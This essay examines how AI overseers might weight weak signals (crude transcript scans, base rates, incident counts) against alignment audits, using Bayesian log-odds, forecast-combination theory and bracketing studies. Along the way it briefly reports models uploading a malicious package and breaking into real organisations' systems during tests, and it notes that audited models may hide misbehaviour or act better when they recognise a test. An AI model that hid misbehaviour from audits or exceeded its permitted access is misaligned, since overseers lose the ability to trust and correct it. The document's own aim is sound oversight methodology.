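# Should weak but independent signals get a vote in AI oversight decisions?

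## What a weak signal is, and what it means to give it a vote

AI oversight means deciding whether to release a particular AI model, restrict it, investigate it further or stop it. Developers make most of these decisions, and regulators and outside auditors make some. They rely on evidence that takes a lot of resources to produce, chiefly the alignment audit, a set of tests, mostly run before release, that look for misaligned behaviour such as deception or cooperation with misuse. One system card from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists four main sources for this work: reports from pilot use, monitoring of internal deployment, a review of training data and an automated behavioural audit. Overseers also use interpretability, the study of a model's internal activations, and monitors, which are programs or models that review another model's text or actions and flag suspicious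 ones.

Suppose an audit of a model finds no problems, but a simple search of the model's transcripts finds web addresses that should not be there. The search often finds them in harmless models too. The overseer must decide whether to release the model, investigate it or hold it back.

The audit is a much better instrument than the check that gave the warning, but even good audits miss things. Before Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model. In September, Anthropic published an analysis of four security incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a test. The company wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe. A cruder check that fails for different reasons might add something,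 and the question is how much.

### Three kinds of weak signal

A signal is any observation or number that bears on whether a model has misbehaved or will misbehave. A weak signal is noisy or crude, so it shifts the estimated odds of misbehaviour only slightly.

Crude behavioural rules, such as the search for web addresses, match some surface feature of what a model does without interpreting it. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable cases, before anyone examines the case at hand. One example is the share of a developer's earlier models that misbehaved after a clean audit. Incident statistics count actual failures, at the developer or elsewhere. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs had found three incidents in which a model broke into the systems of real organisations. That rate, about one in 47,000 runs, is rather weak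 evidence about the next model, which will have different training and run under different conditions.

Base rates and incident counts naturally serve as the starting probability in the calculation. An overseer who sets that probability from the record of earlier models and then adds the record as a separate warning has counted it twice.

### What a signal is worth

A signal's value as evidence depends on how often it fires on misbehaving models and how often it fires on sound ones. Suppose the crude rule fires on 30 percent of misbehaving models and 10 percent of sound ones (its false positive rate). Dividing 30 by 10 gives a likelihood ratio of 3, which means the rule is three times as likely to fire if a model is misbehaving as if it is sound. When the rule doesn't fire, the likelihood ratio is 70 percent divided by 90 percent, or about 0.78, which is slight evidence that the model is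 sound. An overseer who counts the warnings but ignores the cases where the rule doesn't fire will increasingly overestimate the chance that the model is misbehaving.

The clean audit works the same way, except that it lowers the odds of misbehavior. If 4.5 percent of misbehaving models and 90 percent of sound ones pass the audit, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/20.

Under Bayes' rule, the odds after a signal are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. If the prior probability of misbehaviour is 1 percent, the prior odds are 1 to 99. The audit divides the odds by 20 and the warning multiplies them by 3. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each signal contributes a fixed number of points whatever the starting odds. The statistician I. J. Good surveyed this way of measuring evidence in *Weight of Evidence*. One of its units is the deciban, and a value in decibans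 is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds or of the likelihood ratio.

| | Odds of misbehaviour | Probability | Log-odds (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 to 99 | 1% | −20.0 |
| After the clean audit (−13.0) | 1 to 1,980 | 0.05% | −33.0 |
| After the warning (+4.8) | 1 to 660 | 0.15% | −28.2 |

Alan Turing, who used the unit in wartime codebreaking, thought that one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, was roughly the smallest difference in likelihood that a person could perceive. The Cultural Cognition Project's blog post *Anyone who doesn’t agree must be a Marxist!* says he based this only on long practice. By that standard, the warning is no more than noticeable. It triples the probability of misbehavior, but only about one in 660 models with this combination of results is misbehaving.

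### When the numbers may be added

Adding log-odds in this way is valid only if the signals are conditionally independent. This means that among misbehaving models, and separately among sound ones, the audit's result does not help predict whether the rule fires. Two good signals can meet this condition and still agree often, because both respond to whether the model is misbehaving. They violate it if they tend to make errors on the same models.

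Suppose the misbehaving models that pass the audit are the ones that hide their misbehavior, and the rule fires on only 10 percent of them, the same rate as for sound models. Among models that have passed the audit, the ratio is then 1 instead of 3, so a warning leaves the probability of misbehavior at 0.05 percent. Dependence between the rule and the audit can also help. If the audit mostly misses models that are clumsy in some way it never tests, and the rule fires on 60 percent of those, the ratio is 6 and a warning raises the probability to 0.3 percent. The overseer therefore needs to know how well the rule detects the misbehaving models that the audit misses, which the rule's overall accuracy doesn't show. Data on those models are the scarcest.

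*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives a formula for how often two reviewers miss the same fault. If each reviewer misses 20 percent of faults, both miss the same fault 4 percent of the time when their misses are unrelated, and 12 percent of the time when the correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of 1 the rate is 20 percent, because the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

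Partly dependent evidence still has some value, and it can be discounted too much. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built simulated cases in which every report was right 65 percent of the time and each source gave three reports. Three agreeing reports from one source were equivalent to three independent reports when their errors were unrelated, 1.7 when the correlation between their errors was 0.3, 1.27 when it was 0.6, and one when the reports were copies. Shao and colleagues then told language models to count each source only once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule in all 744 cases where the errors were unrelated, and their probability estimates moved further from the correct ones. Ignoring the cruder of two related checks can therefore be as much of a mistake as treating the two as independent.

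In practice people often add the numbers anyway. The naive Bayes classifier, a standard machine learning tool, assumes that signals are independent within each class. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that its probabilities usually come out too close to 0 or 1. It still tends to rank cases correctly, so Elkan advises keeping the ranking and finding the cut-off by trial on real cases. That is good advice for credit cards, where there are many cases, but an overseer of frontier models has only a handful on which to test a cut-off.

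### The strong evidence may be weaker than it looks

Everything so far has taken the audit's ratio of 1/20 for granted. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what a clean result is worth when the evaluation consists of a fixed number of test prompts. Let the two hypotheses be a higher and a lower rate of harmful output. The likelihood ratio of seeing no harm at all in n independent prompts is

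[(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ.

If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful output, the likelihood ratio for a harmful-output rate of 1 percent against half a percent is about 1/14, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. For rates of 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77, or about one deciban, which Turing thought was about the smallest weight of evidence a person could notice. At these lower rates, a single harmful output among the 520 gives a ratio of 1.54, which is stronger evidence for the higher rate than no harmful outputs would be for the lower one.

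Whether a signal is strong or weak therefore depends on the kind of misbehaviour. An evaluation can be excellent at detecting common failures and nearly useless for rare ones. If 0.77 replaces 1/20 in the worked example, the probability after the audit is 0.77 percent, and the same crude warning raises it to 2.3 percent.

Kaur adds that a skilled attacker's campaign can separate safe from unsafe models far better than a list of prompts can, but a laboratory must try the campaign on a model known to have the fault to learn how well it works. Laboratories routinely build such models, Kaur writes, but almost none publish the result. A pass is even weaker evidence if the model recognises the test and behaves better during it. The ratios in the worked example are invented, and in most real cases somebody would have to invent them too.

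### From a probability to a decision

A probability of 0.15 percent does not by itself tell anyone what to do. That depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that the model is misbehaving, F the cost of a false alarm (holding back a sound model) and M the cost of a miss (releasing a misbehaving one). Correct decisions cost nothing. Holding the model then costs (1 − p)F on average, and releasing it costs pM. Holding is cheaper when

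pM > (1 − p)F, that is, when p > F / (F + M).

Elkan derives this threshold for any choice between two classes and concludes that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Kaur's equivalent rule is to release as long as the odds of elevated risk are no higher than F/M.

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1 percent. The overseer would release the model at 0.05 percent, before the warning, and hold it at 0.15 percent, after the warning. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent and the overseer releases the model either way. The warning in this example can change the decision only if a miss is between 660 and 1,980 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the overseer releases the model even with the warning, and above it the overseer would have held the model on the clean audit alone.

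That window is narrow, and most weak signals would be useless if the only choices were to release or hold. Doctors have long had a third option, which is to order another test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for a physician who is unsure of a diagnosis. The physician withholds treatment below the lower threshold and treats at once above the upper one. A further test is worth its risks and costs only between the two. Release, investigate and hold correspond quite well to withholding treatment, testing and treating.

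The lower threshold can be far below the upper one. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and an investigation is a tenth as bad as a false alarm and always finds the truth. Investigating is worthwhile when pM exceeds the loss from the investigation itself, which happens above a probability of about 0.1 percent. The warning raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.15 percent, enough to justify an investigation but far too little to justify a hold. If the investigation would find a real fault only half the time, the lower threshold doubles to about 0.2 percent, and the warning no longer justifies investigating. Weak signals are therefore most useful when an easy and reliable follow-up check is available.

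There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these thresholds. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) report in *The threshold model revisited* that clinicians have made little use of the model because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. They attribute this partly to double counting, since a bad outcome that is part of the disease's definition enters both the probability and the harm. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If "misbehaving" means "will cause a serious incident", p already includes the chance of an incident, which must not be counted again in M. Nobody can say, either, whether missing a misaligned model is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, and the result of the worked example depends on which it is.

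### Vote, trigger, veto, override

Giving a weak signal a vote means letting it move the combined estimate by a preset weight. In the example, the rule adds 4.8 decibans when it fires and subtracts 1.1 when it doesn't, and all the other evidence still counts. The weight has to be preset because anyone who picks it after seeing which way the signal points can reach whatever decision they like.

A trigger starts further inquiry without deciding the outcome. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents in 2026, it ran a crude scan over roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which cut the reading by 98 percent, and a Claude model reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The 9.2 million flagged transcripts led to only those four incidents, seven test runs in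 all, so a flag alone could not have justified stopping anything.

A veto acts like a vote of unlimited weight, because one signal can block an action no matter how much reassuring evidence there is. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers work this way, since one flagged turn is enough to end a session. When the company ran them over the transcripts of three of the incidents, they flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each and would have blocked all three. The company leaves them out of its cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much there. False alarms add up when several signals each have a veto, and they add up faster when the signals' errors are independent. One rule with a false positive rate of 10 percent blocks a tenth of all sound models, and five such rules with unrelated errors block 41 percent.

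An override lets a person replace the combined result with their own judgement. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a mode in which a classifier denies dangerous actions. After three denials in a row, the tool prompts the user to decide whether to approve the action, and the user's answer prevails. A person may override a result because they know something that no rule captures, or because they are tired or want the release to go ahead. Since an override has no fixed weight, it is hard to check afterwards which reason applied.

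Only real cases can settle two questions that the arithmetic leaves open. The first is how independent a given signal is of the evidence already available. Forecasting researchers have studied this through the correlation of errors and through bracketing, which is how often two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. The second is which form of influence suits the signal, given how often it is wrong and what a second look would require.

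## Two airline forecasts: when a worse forecast earns a weight

Much of the theory of combining forecasts goes back to a short example in Bates and Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger data and found that the combined set could have a lower mean squared error than either original. Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, so large errors count disproportionately.

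Both forecasts are of the passenger miles flown in each month of 1953. One came from exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives the recent ones more weight, and the other from a Box-Jenkins model, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the monthly errors. The mean squared error was 196 for the smoothing forecasts and 188 for the Box-Jenkins forecasts. A plain average of the two had an error of 150, a fifth less than the Box-Jenkins forecasts alone.

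In July one forecast was 24 too high and the other 10 too low, so the average was 7 too high. In March both were too low, by 18 and 24, so the average was 21 too low. The forecasts missed in opposite directions in five of the twelve months, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.56. If the errors had been the same size but uncorrelated, the average would have had a mean squared error of about 96.

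These two forecasts were almost equally good. An overseer of AI models more often has one good signal and one poor one, and wants to know whether the poor one should get any weight.

### The best weight

Call the error size of the better forecast s₁ and that of the worse one s₂, where error size means the standard deviation of the errors. Assume that both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that neither runs high or low on average. Let r be the correlation between their errors and w the weight on the worse forecast, which leaves 1 − w for the better one. The variance of the combined error is

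V(w) = (1 − w)²s₁² + w²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)r s₁s₂.

Squaring the weights is what makes averaging work. A forecast with a weight of 0.1 brings in only a hundredth of its own variance. The last term is the cost of errors that the two forecasts share. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives the weight with the lowest variance:

w* = (s₁² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂).

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless they never differ. The sign of the weight therefore depends on the numerator, and the worse forecast earns a positive weight only if

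r < s₁ / s₂.

For the worse forecast to earn a weight, the correlation between the two forecasts' errors must be below the ratio of the better forecast's error size to the worse one's. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) examines this condition in detail.

When the better forecast is 10 too high, the worse one is on average 10 × r s₂/s₁ too high. If that is 6, the worse forecast tends to lie between the better one and the truth, so moving a little towards it helps. If it is 18, the worse forecast tends to be further from the truth than the better one, in the same direction, so moving towards it hurts.

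Suppose we estimate how often a model misbehaves in two ways, from an audit and from a record of past incidents. The audit estimate has a standard error of 1, and the incident estimate has one of 3. The audit estimate alone has a variance of 1.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the incident record | Variance with that weight | Variance of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
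| 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.98 | 2.80 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.125 | 0.90 | 3.40 |

Even in the best of these cases, when the errors are unrelated, the variance falls by only 10 percent and the typical error by 5 percent. A correlation of 0.2 between the errors removes most of that gain, and at a correlation of 1/3 the incident record adds nothing.

### Noise matters less than shared error

A very noisy forecast meets the condition only if its errors have a very low correlation with those of the better forecast, but adding noise doesn't make the condition harder to meet. Multiplying both sides by s₁s₂ gives r s₁s₂ < s₁², where the left side is the covariance of the two errors, which measures the error they have in common. Adding pure noise to the worse forecast raises s₂ and lowers r in the same proportion, so the covariance doesn't change.

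A second forecast with an error size of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.4 with the first has a best weight of about 0.2. If random noise doubles its error size to 3, the correlation halves to 0.2 and the best weight drops to 0.045, which is still positive. More noise can make the weight too small to be useful, but the weight falls to zero or below only when the two forecasts share enough error.

If a reviewer reads the audit report and adds some random judgement of their own, their estimate contains all of the audit's error plus any error they add. That puts the estimate exactly on the boundary, where its best weight is zero, however careful the reviewer is.

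The same holds for a base rate that the main forecast has already used properly, because adding it again would count it twice. The base rate does earn a weight when the main forecast overreacts to the details of the case, because pulling the forecast back towards the usual outcome then removes some of the error. Machete (2012), in *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts*, studies a similar method, which mixes a model's forecast with the long-run distribution of outcomes, and uses the Bank of England's inflation forecasts as the example. Mixing can help when the model is wrong in some respect, but it cannot by itself make the forecast more precise, so Machete also rescales the spread of the model's forecast.

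### When the best weight is negative

At a correlation of 0.6, the best weight on the incident record is −0.125, and the variance falls to 0.90 again. A negative weight moves the combination away from the worse forecast. If the better forecast is 100 and the worse one is 116, the combination is 1.125 × 100 − 0.125 × 116 = 98. Radchenko and colleagues explain that the errors are so strongly correlated that both forecasts have probably missed on the same side, the worse one by more. The gap between them then indicates which way to correct the better forecast, and roughly how far.

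For an overseer, a negative weight would mean treating a high incident count as a reason to lower the estimate. Few could defend that to a regulator. It could also make the estimate less accurate, because a weight of −0.125 raises the variance to 1.41 if the correlation is really zero.

Negative weights are also unstable. With error sizes of 1 and 1.1, the best weight on the worse forecast is 0.19 at a correlation of 0.85 and −0.38 at a correlation of 0.95. Radchenko and colleagues found that negative weights typically emerge when forecasts are highly correlated and about equally good. The usual remedy is to replace a negative weight with zero, which often improves the combined forecast by making the weights more stable, though Radchenko and colleagues call zero an arbitrary cut-off. In the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, a tuned cut-off could beat equal weights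 by more than 10 percent for inflation and more than 20 percent for unemployment. Tuning requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes, so when there isn't one, zero is a sensible floor for a weak signal's weight.

### An equal say is usually too much

A plain average of two forecasts beats the better one only if s₂² + 2r s₁s₂ < 3s₁². If their errors are unrelated, the worse forecast's error size must be less than √3, or about 1.73, times the better one's. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 1.30. The incident record's error size is well above both limits, and averaging it equally with the audit gives 2.5 times the audit's variance even if their errors are unrelated. Averaging a larger group of forecasts doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations* (2020) finds that an average still has some probability of doing worse than the best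 forecast in it.

A small weight leaves much more room for error. The variance rises equally fast on either side of the best weight, w*, so any weight between zero and 2w* gives a lower variance than ignoring the signal. If the best weight is 0.1, any positive preset weight below 0.2 helps. An overseer who can say only that a signal deserves a weight of roughly 0.05 to 0.1 can still improve the estimate.

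### Ten sources that count as fewer than two

The same algebra shows what a crowd of similar sources is worth. If n sources have equal error sizes and every pair has an error correlation of r, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent sources. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, take this formula from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r and never passes it. At a correlation of 0.6, ten sources count as 1.56, and no number of them can count as more than 1.67.

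Broomell and Budescu collect correlations between real experts, and many are at least that high. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell in a year, all using the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between them was 0.60, which would make the thirteen worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. In the medical studies the correlations ran from 0.76 to 0.79. These numbers probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the formula needs the correlation between people's errors, and the correlation between their forecasts also includes agreement from tracking the truth.

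The best argument for weak independent signals is the limit on how much correlated ones can improve an average. Suppose an overseer has ten evaluations, each with an error size of 1 and a pairwise error correlation of 0.6. Their average has a variance of 0.64. Adding an eleventh evaluation of the same kind lowers that by 0.6 percent. Adding the incident record instead, whose errors are three times as large but unrelated to the others, lowers it by 6.6 percent, to just under 0.60. No number of extra evaluations could do as well, because the variance of their average never falls below 0.60.

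But nearly all of that gain disappears if the incident record's errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with those of each evaluation. Averaging the ten evaluations removes most of their separate errors and leaves mostly the error they share, so a new signal is useful if it lacks that shared error.

### The forecast combination puzzle

For more than fifty years, forecasters have estimated error sizes and correlations from past data and put them into the formula for the best weights. The results have often been worse than a plain average. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle.

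Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review the evidence in *Forecast combinations*. In an early forecasting competition with 1,001 data series, a plain average outperformed the individual methods. In the later M4 competition, an equal-weight combination still came third on the yearly series. Bates and Granger had themselves recognized that forecasters can rarely estimate the correlations well, so they suggested ignoring them and weighting each forecast in inverse proportion to its past squared errors. Later studies with more series and more forecasts supported this approach.

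Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, trace the puzzle to error in the estimated weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, work out what that error costs. If the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts being combined, the variance becomes

V(average weight) + (variance of the weight) × (variance of the gap between the forecasts).

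Using the same data to produce the forecasts and the weight can also bias the combination, even if each forecast was unbiased. The "optimal" combination may then be less accurate than a plain average, or even than one of the original forecasts.

In the airline example, estimating the weights could add much more error than the best weights would remove. With hindsight, the best weights for 1953 were about 0.47 and 0.53, which would have lowered the mean squared error from 149.98 to 149.87. The mean squared difference between the two forecasts was about 168, so estimating the weight with a standard error of 0.1 would have added about 1.7 to the mean squared error, some sixteen times the possible gain.

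According to *From Many Models, One* (2025), Elliott and Liao (2025) show in *Combining Forecasts* that the gains from optimal weights can be small in realistic situations, even before accounting for estimation error.

Estimated weights sometimes outperform equal weights. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal weights are exactly optimal when each forecast's error variance, plus its covariances with all the others, adds up to the same total. For two forecasts, this means equal error sizes. The paper then blends equal and estimated weights, in proportions estimated from the data, to combine 13 predictors of American stock returns. One month ahead, the resulting weights were almost equal, and the blend beat the historical average even in cases where equal weights and estimated weights each fell short of it. At horizons of one and two years,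 versions of the estimated weights performed best.

### What the puzzle means when misbehaviour is rare

An overseer has far less data on serious misbehaviour than a forecaster has on inflation or air travel. If the measured error correlation across 20 cases is 0.3, the usual 95 percent interval for the true value runs from about −0.16 to 0.66. That interval covers every row of the table above, from a useful signal to one with a negative weight. With the same measured correlation across only five cases, the interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.9.

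Shared false alarms are easier to study than shared misses, because there are plenty of sound models to run both checks on. Laboratories can build faulty models on purpose to count shared misses. But Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out that more data should give better weights only if the process that produces the errors stays the same. A planted fault may differ from one that arises in training, and next year's models will differ from this year's.

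The forecasters' advice to ignore correlations doesn't suit every case, though. Ignoring them is harmless when two forecasts are equally good, because the best weight is then one half whatever the correlation, and most of the forecasts that economists pool are fairly similar in quality. But with error sizes of 1 and 3, the correlation determines whether the weaker forecast should count at all. Ignoring it means giving the weaker forecast a weight of 0.1, the best weight for unrelated errors. If the true correlation is above about 0.19, that weight makes the estimate worse than the better forecast alone.

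Halving the weight from 0.1 to 0.05 keeps three quarters of the possible gain if the errors are unrelated, and the incident record still helps until the correlation reaches about 0.26. If the correlation turns out to be 0.6, a weight of 0.05 raises the variance by 10 percent, compared with 22 percent for a weight of 0.1. So when misbehaviour is too rare for anyone to estimate the correlation, it is reasonable to give a weak signal a preset weight well below what independence would justify, and zero weight if there is good reason to think it misses the same problems as the main evidence.

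### Where the model breaks

All these results assume unbiased forecasts. A constant bias of b in the weak signal adds (wb)² to the mean squared error of the combination. If the incident record is 3 too high on average, giving it a weight of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the error, which cancels nearly all of the 10 percent gain. An overseer who knows the bias can subtract it, but learning it requires a record of outcomes.

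The airline forecasts also had this problem, since their average was too high in every month from June to December. Liu and Vasnev correct each month's combined forecast by half of the previous month's error, which cuts the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than averaging achieved. The correction needs prompt feedback. In their tests on American economic forecasts, the benefit largely disappeared when forecasters looked four quarters ahead. An overseer may learn of a missed fault only months after the release, if at all.

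Squared error also penalizes an estimate that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. That is hard to accept for a release decision, where missing a dangerous model may be a hundred times as harmful as a needless delay. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that the best weights depend strongly on such asymmetries.

The most serious difficulty is that passenger miles are a quantity, while misbehaviour is often a yes-or-no question. A weighted average with positive weights always lies between its inputs. Suppose the base rate of misbehaviour is 1 percent and two independent warnings each have a likelihood ratio of 3. Either warning alone raises the probability to 2.9 percent, and averaging the two results leaves it there. Both together should raise it to 8.3 percent, which we get by adding the log of each likelihood ratio to the log-odds of the base rate. For yes-or-no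 questions, a vote should therefore add points to the log-odds, and a discount for shared error should reduce those points.

The correlation condition has a counterpart here. Among models that have passed the audit, a warning with a likelihood ratio of 1 is like a forecast with zero weight. The ratio can also fall below 1 if misbehaving models that get past the audit are unusually careful. A crude rule might flag 5 percent of them and 10 percent of sound models, in which case a warning would be mild evidence that the model is sound.

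A low correlation between yes-or-no errors can also be misleading. Suppose the audit misses 4.5 percent of misbehaving models and the crude rule misses 70 percent. Even if the rule misses every model that the audit misses, the correlation between their misses is only 0.14, because the rule also misses so many others. That correlation would be excellent for two airline forecasts, but here it is the highest possible with these miss rates, and the rule catches nothing that the audit missed.

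## Experiments on averaging: how often two estimates straddle the truth

Psychologists who study advice use a simpler measure than error correlation to judge whether a second opinion adds anything. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) introduced the term "bracketing" for two estimates that fall on opposite sides of the truth. The bracketing rate is the share of cases in which this happens.

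Suppose a model breaks some rule in 60 of every 1,000 runs, and two checks estimate that number. If the estimates are 50 and 80, they are off by 10 and 20, or 15 on average. Their average, 65, is off by only 5 because the underestimate cancels part of the overestimate. If the estimates are 70 and 90, they are off by 10 and 30, or 20 on average. Their average, 80, is also off by 20 because both estimates are too high, and the overseer would have done better with the 70 alone.

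Averaging does exactly as well as the average judge when the estimates fall on the same side of the truth, and better when they bracket it. Larrick and Soll state the guarantee for convex loss functions, in which each further unit of error adds at least as much loss as the one before. An overseer who would otherwise pick one of the two checks at random should therefore always average them.

But an overseer with a good audit isn't picking an estimate at random, and the average of two estimates that bracket the truth doesn't always beat the better one. Estimates of 50 and 110 also bracket a true value of 60, but their average is 80, which is off by 20. That is better than the mean error of 30 but twice the error of using 50 alone. Giving the worse estimate a weight of 0.1 would have produced 56, which is off by 4.

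### What people expect from averaging

Larrick and Soll suspected that many people don't believe even the guarantee against the average judge. They ran four experiments. In the first, participants reasoned from summaries of how accurate the judges had been, in the second from specific pairs of estimates, and in the third about averaging in general. In all three, participants commonly thought that the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than the average judge. This misconception became less common as the bracketing rate they saw or assumed went up and, in the second experiment, when the researchers made the bracketing easier to see. In the fourth experiment, the researchers looked for causes and found faulty rules of inference and difficulty in working through the possible cases.

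A later survey shows how strong the belief is. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, told 96 American adults about five people who forecast attendance at a film series. The best forecaster was off by an average of 10 people per film, and the others by 20, 30, 40 and 50. When asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would be, 67 of the adults answered 30.

That answer is right only if all five forecasters always miss in the same direction. Suppose instead that each forecaster always misses by the stated amount but is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the others do. The average is then off by about 12, which is far better than 30 but still worse than the best forecaster's 10. Someone who expects 30 will see no point in listening to the weaker forecasters, while someone who has heard that crowds are wise may give them an equal say and do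 slightly worse than the best forecaster alone.

### When averaging beats the better estimate

How much bracketing does a weak signal need before it improves on a strong one? Let the strong estimate always be off by a and the weak one by b, with b larger than a, and call the bracketing rate B. The average of the two is off by (b − a)/2 when they bracket the truth and by (a + b)/2 when they don't. Its mean error is

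B(b − a)/2 + (1 − B)(a + b)/2 = (a + b)/2 − Ba.

This is smaller than a, the error of the strong estimate alone, only if

B > (b − a) / (2a).

If the weak estimate's error is twice the strong one's, the two must bracket the truth more than half the time for their equal average to be more accurate than the strong estimate alone. Two unbiased estimates with unrelated errors bracket the truth about half the time, so even with full independence the average would only match the strong estimate. If the weak estimate's error is three times as large, the required rate is above 100 percent, so an equal average can never be more accurate.

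Now give the weak estimate a small weight w instead of one half. When the two bracket the truth, the combined error falls to a − w(a + b), provided that w is no larger than a/(a + b). When they don't, it rises to a + w(b − a). The mean error is

a + w(b − a − 2Bb),

which is smaller than a whenever

B > (1 − a/b) / 2.

The required rate is now 25 percent if the weak estimate's error is twice the strong one's, and 33 percent if it is three times as large. The rate approaches but never reaches 50 percent as the weak signal gets worse. The table gives the mean error of the combination when the strong estimate alone is off by 10.

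| Bracketing rate | Weak error 20, equal average | Weak error 20, weight 0.1 | Weak error 30, equal average | Weak error 30, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 10.2 | 18 | 10.8 |
| 30% | 12 | 9.8 | 17 | 10.2 |
| 40% | 11 | 9.4 | 16 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 10 | 9.0 | 15 | 9.0 |
| 60% | 9 | 8.6 | 14 | 8.4 |

This is the correlation condition from the airline example in another form. If errors have fixed sizes and are as often high as low, their correlation is 1 − 2B, and requiring it to be below a/b gives the same threshold. However, fixing the sizes makes the model overstate the benefit of larger weights. With a weak error of 30 and a bracketing rate of 50 percent, the best weight in the model is a quarter, because at that weight the bracketing errors cancel exactly. Real errors vary in size and rarely cancel exactly. If they follow a bell curve and are unrelated, the best weight is 0.1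 again.

### How often real estimates bracket the truth

Actual bracketing rates can be far below 50 percent. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century, such as the discovery of electricity. The first guesses were off by about 130 years. One group then guessed again, while the other had to assume their first guesses were wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to guess again.

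When students just guessed again, their two guesses bracketed the true date 7.9 percent of the time, and averaging them cut the error by 0.3 percent. When they argued against their first guess before guessing again, the two guesses bracketed the date 13.6 percent of the time, and averaging cut the error by 4.1 percent. A student's first guess and another student's bracketed the date 17.6 percent of the time, and averaging those cut the error by 7.1 percent.

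Averaging could produce these gains at such low bracketing rates because the guesses were about equally good. When a and b are equal, both thresholds are zero and any bracketing helps. But at a rate of 17.6 percent, under the fixed-size model, an equal average improves on the first estimate only if the second one's error is less than 1.35 times as large. Giving the second estimate a small weight helps only if its error is less than 1.54 times as large. For even a small weight to help, a check with three times the error would need to bracket nearly twice as often as these pairs of students did.

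Herzog and Hertwig distinguish random error from systematic error, or bias. Two different people may have bracketed the truth so rarely because students who learned similar history probably share much of their bias. Two checks on an AI model could also share a bias if, say, both count only the misbehaviour that appears in written transcripts. Both would then underestimate the misbehaviour, however different their methods were.

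The bracketing rate picks up a shared bias of this sort, and the correlation doesn't, because correlation measures how errors vary around their own averages. For unbiased errors that follow a bell curve, the two measures are linked by

B = arccos(r) / π,

with the angle in radians. A correlation of 0.56, as in the airline forecasts, implies a bracketing rate of about 31 percent. The actual rate was five months in twelve, or 42 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 15 to 72 percent. Counting brackets is easier than estimating a correlation, but it needs just as long a record.

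It is also easy to raise the bracketing rate without improving the estimates. In *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, participants made a second estimate either from their own perspective or from that of someone who disagreed with them. In one experiment, taking the disagreeing perspective raised the bracketing rate from 21 to 36 percent and lowered the correlation between the two estimates from 0.74 to 0.33, but averaging gave no overall benefit. In a second experiment, the bracketing rate rose from 18 to 42 percent.

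The fixed-size model suggests how this can happen. At a bracketing rate of 21 percent, an equal average beats the first estimate alone only if the second error is less than 1.42 times the first. At 36 percent, the limit is 1.72 times. If trying to disagree pushes the second error past that limit, the extra bracketing isn't enough to make averaging worthwhile. A number drawn at random from a wide enough range would often bracket the truth too. So an overseer can't judge a signal by how often it disagrees with the audit, or even by how often the two bracket the truth, without also knowing how large the signal's errors are.

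### Average the estimates or choose one?

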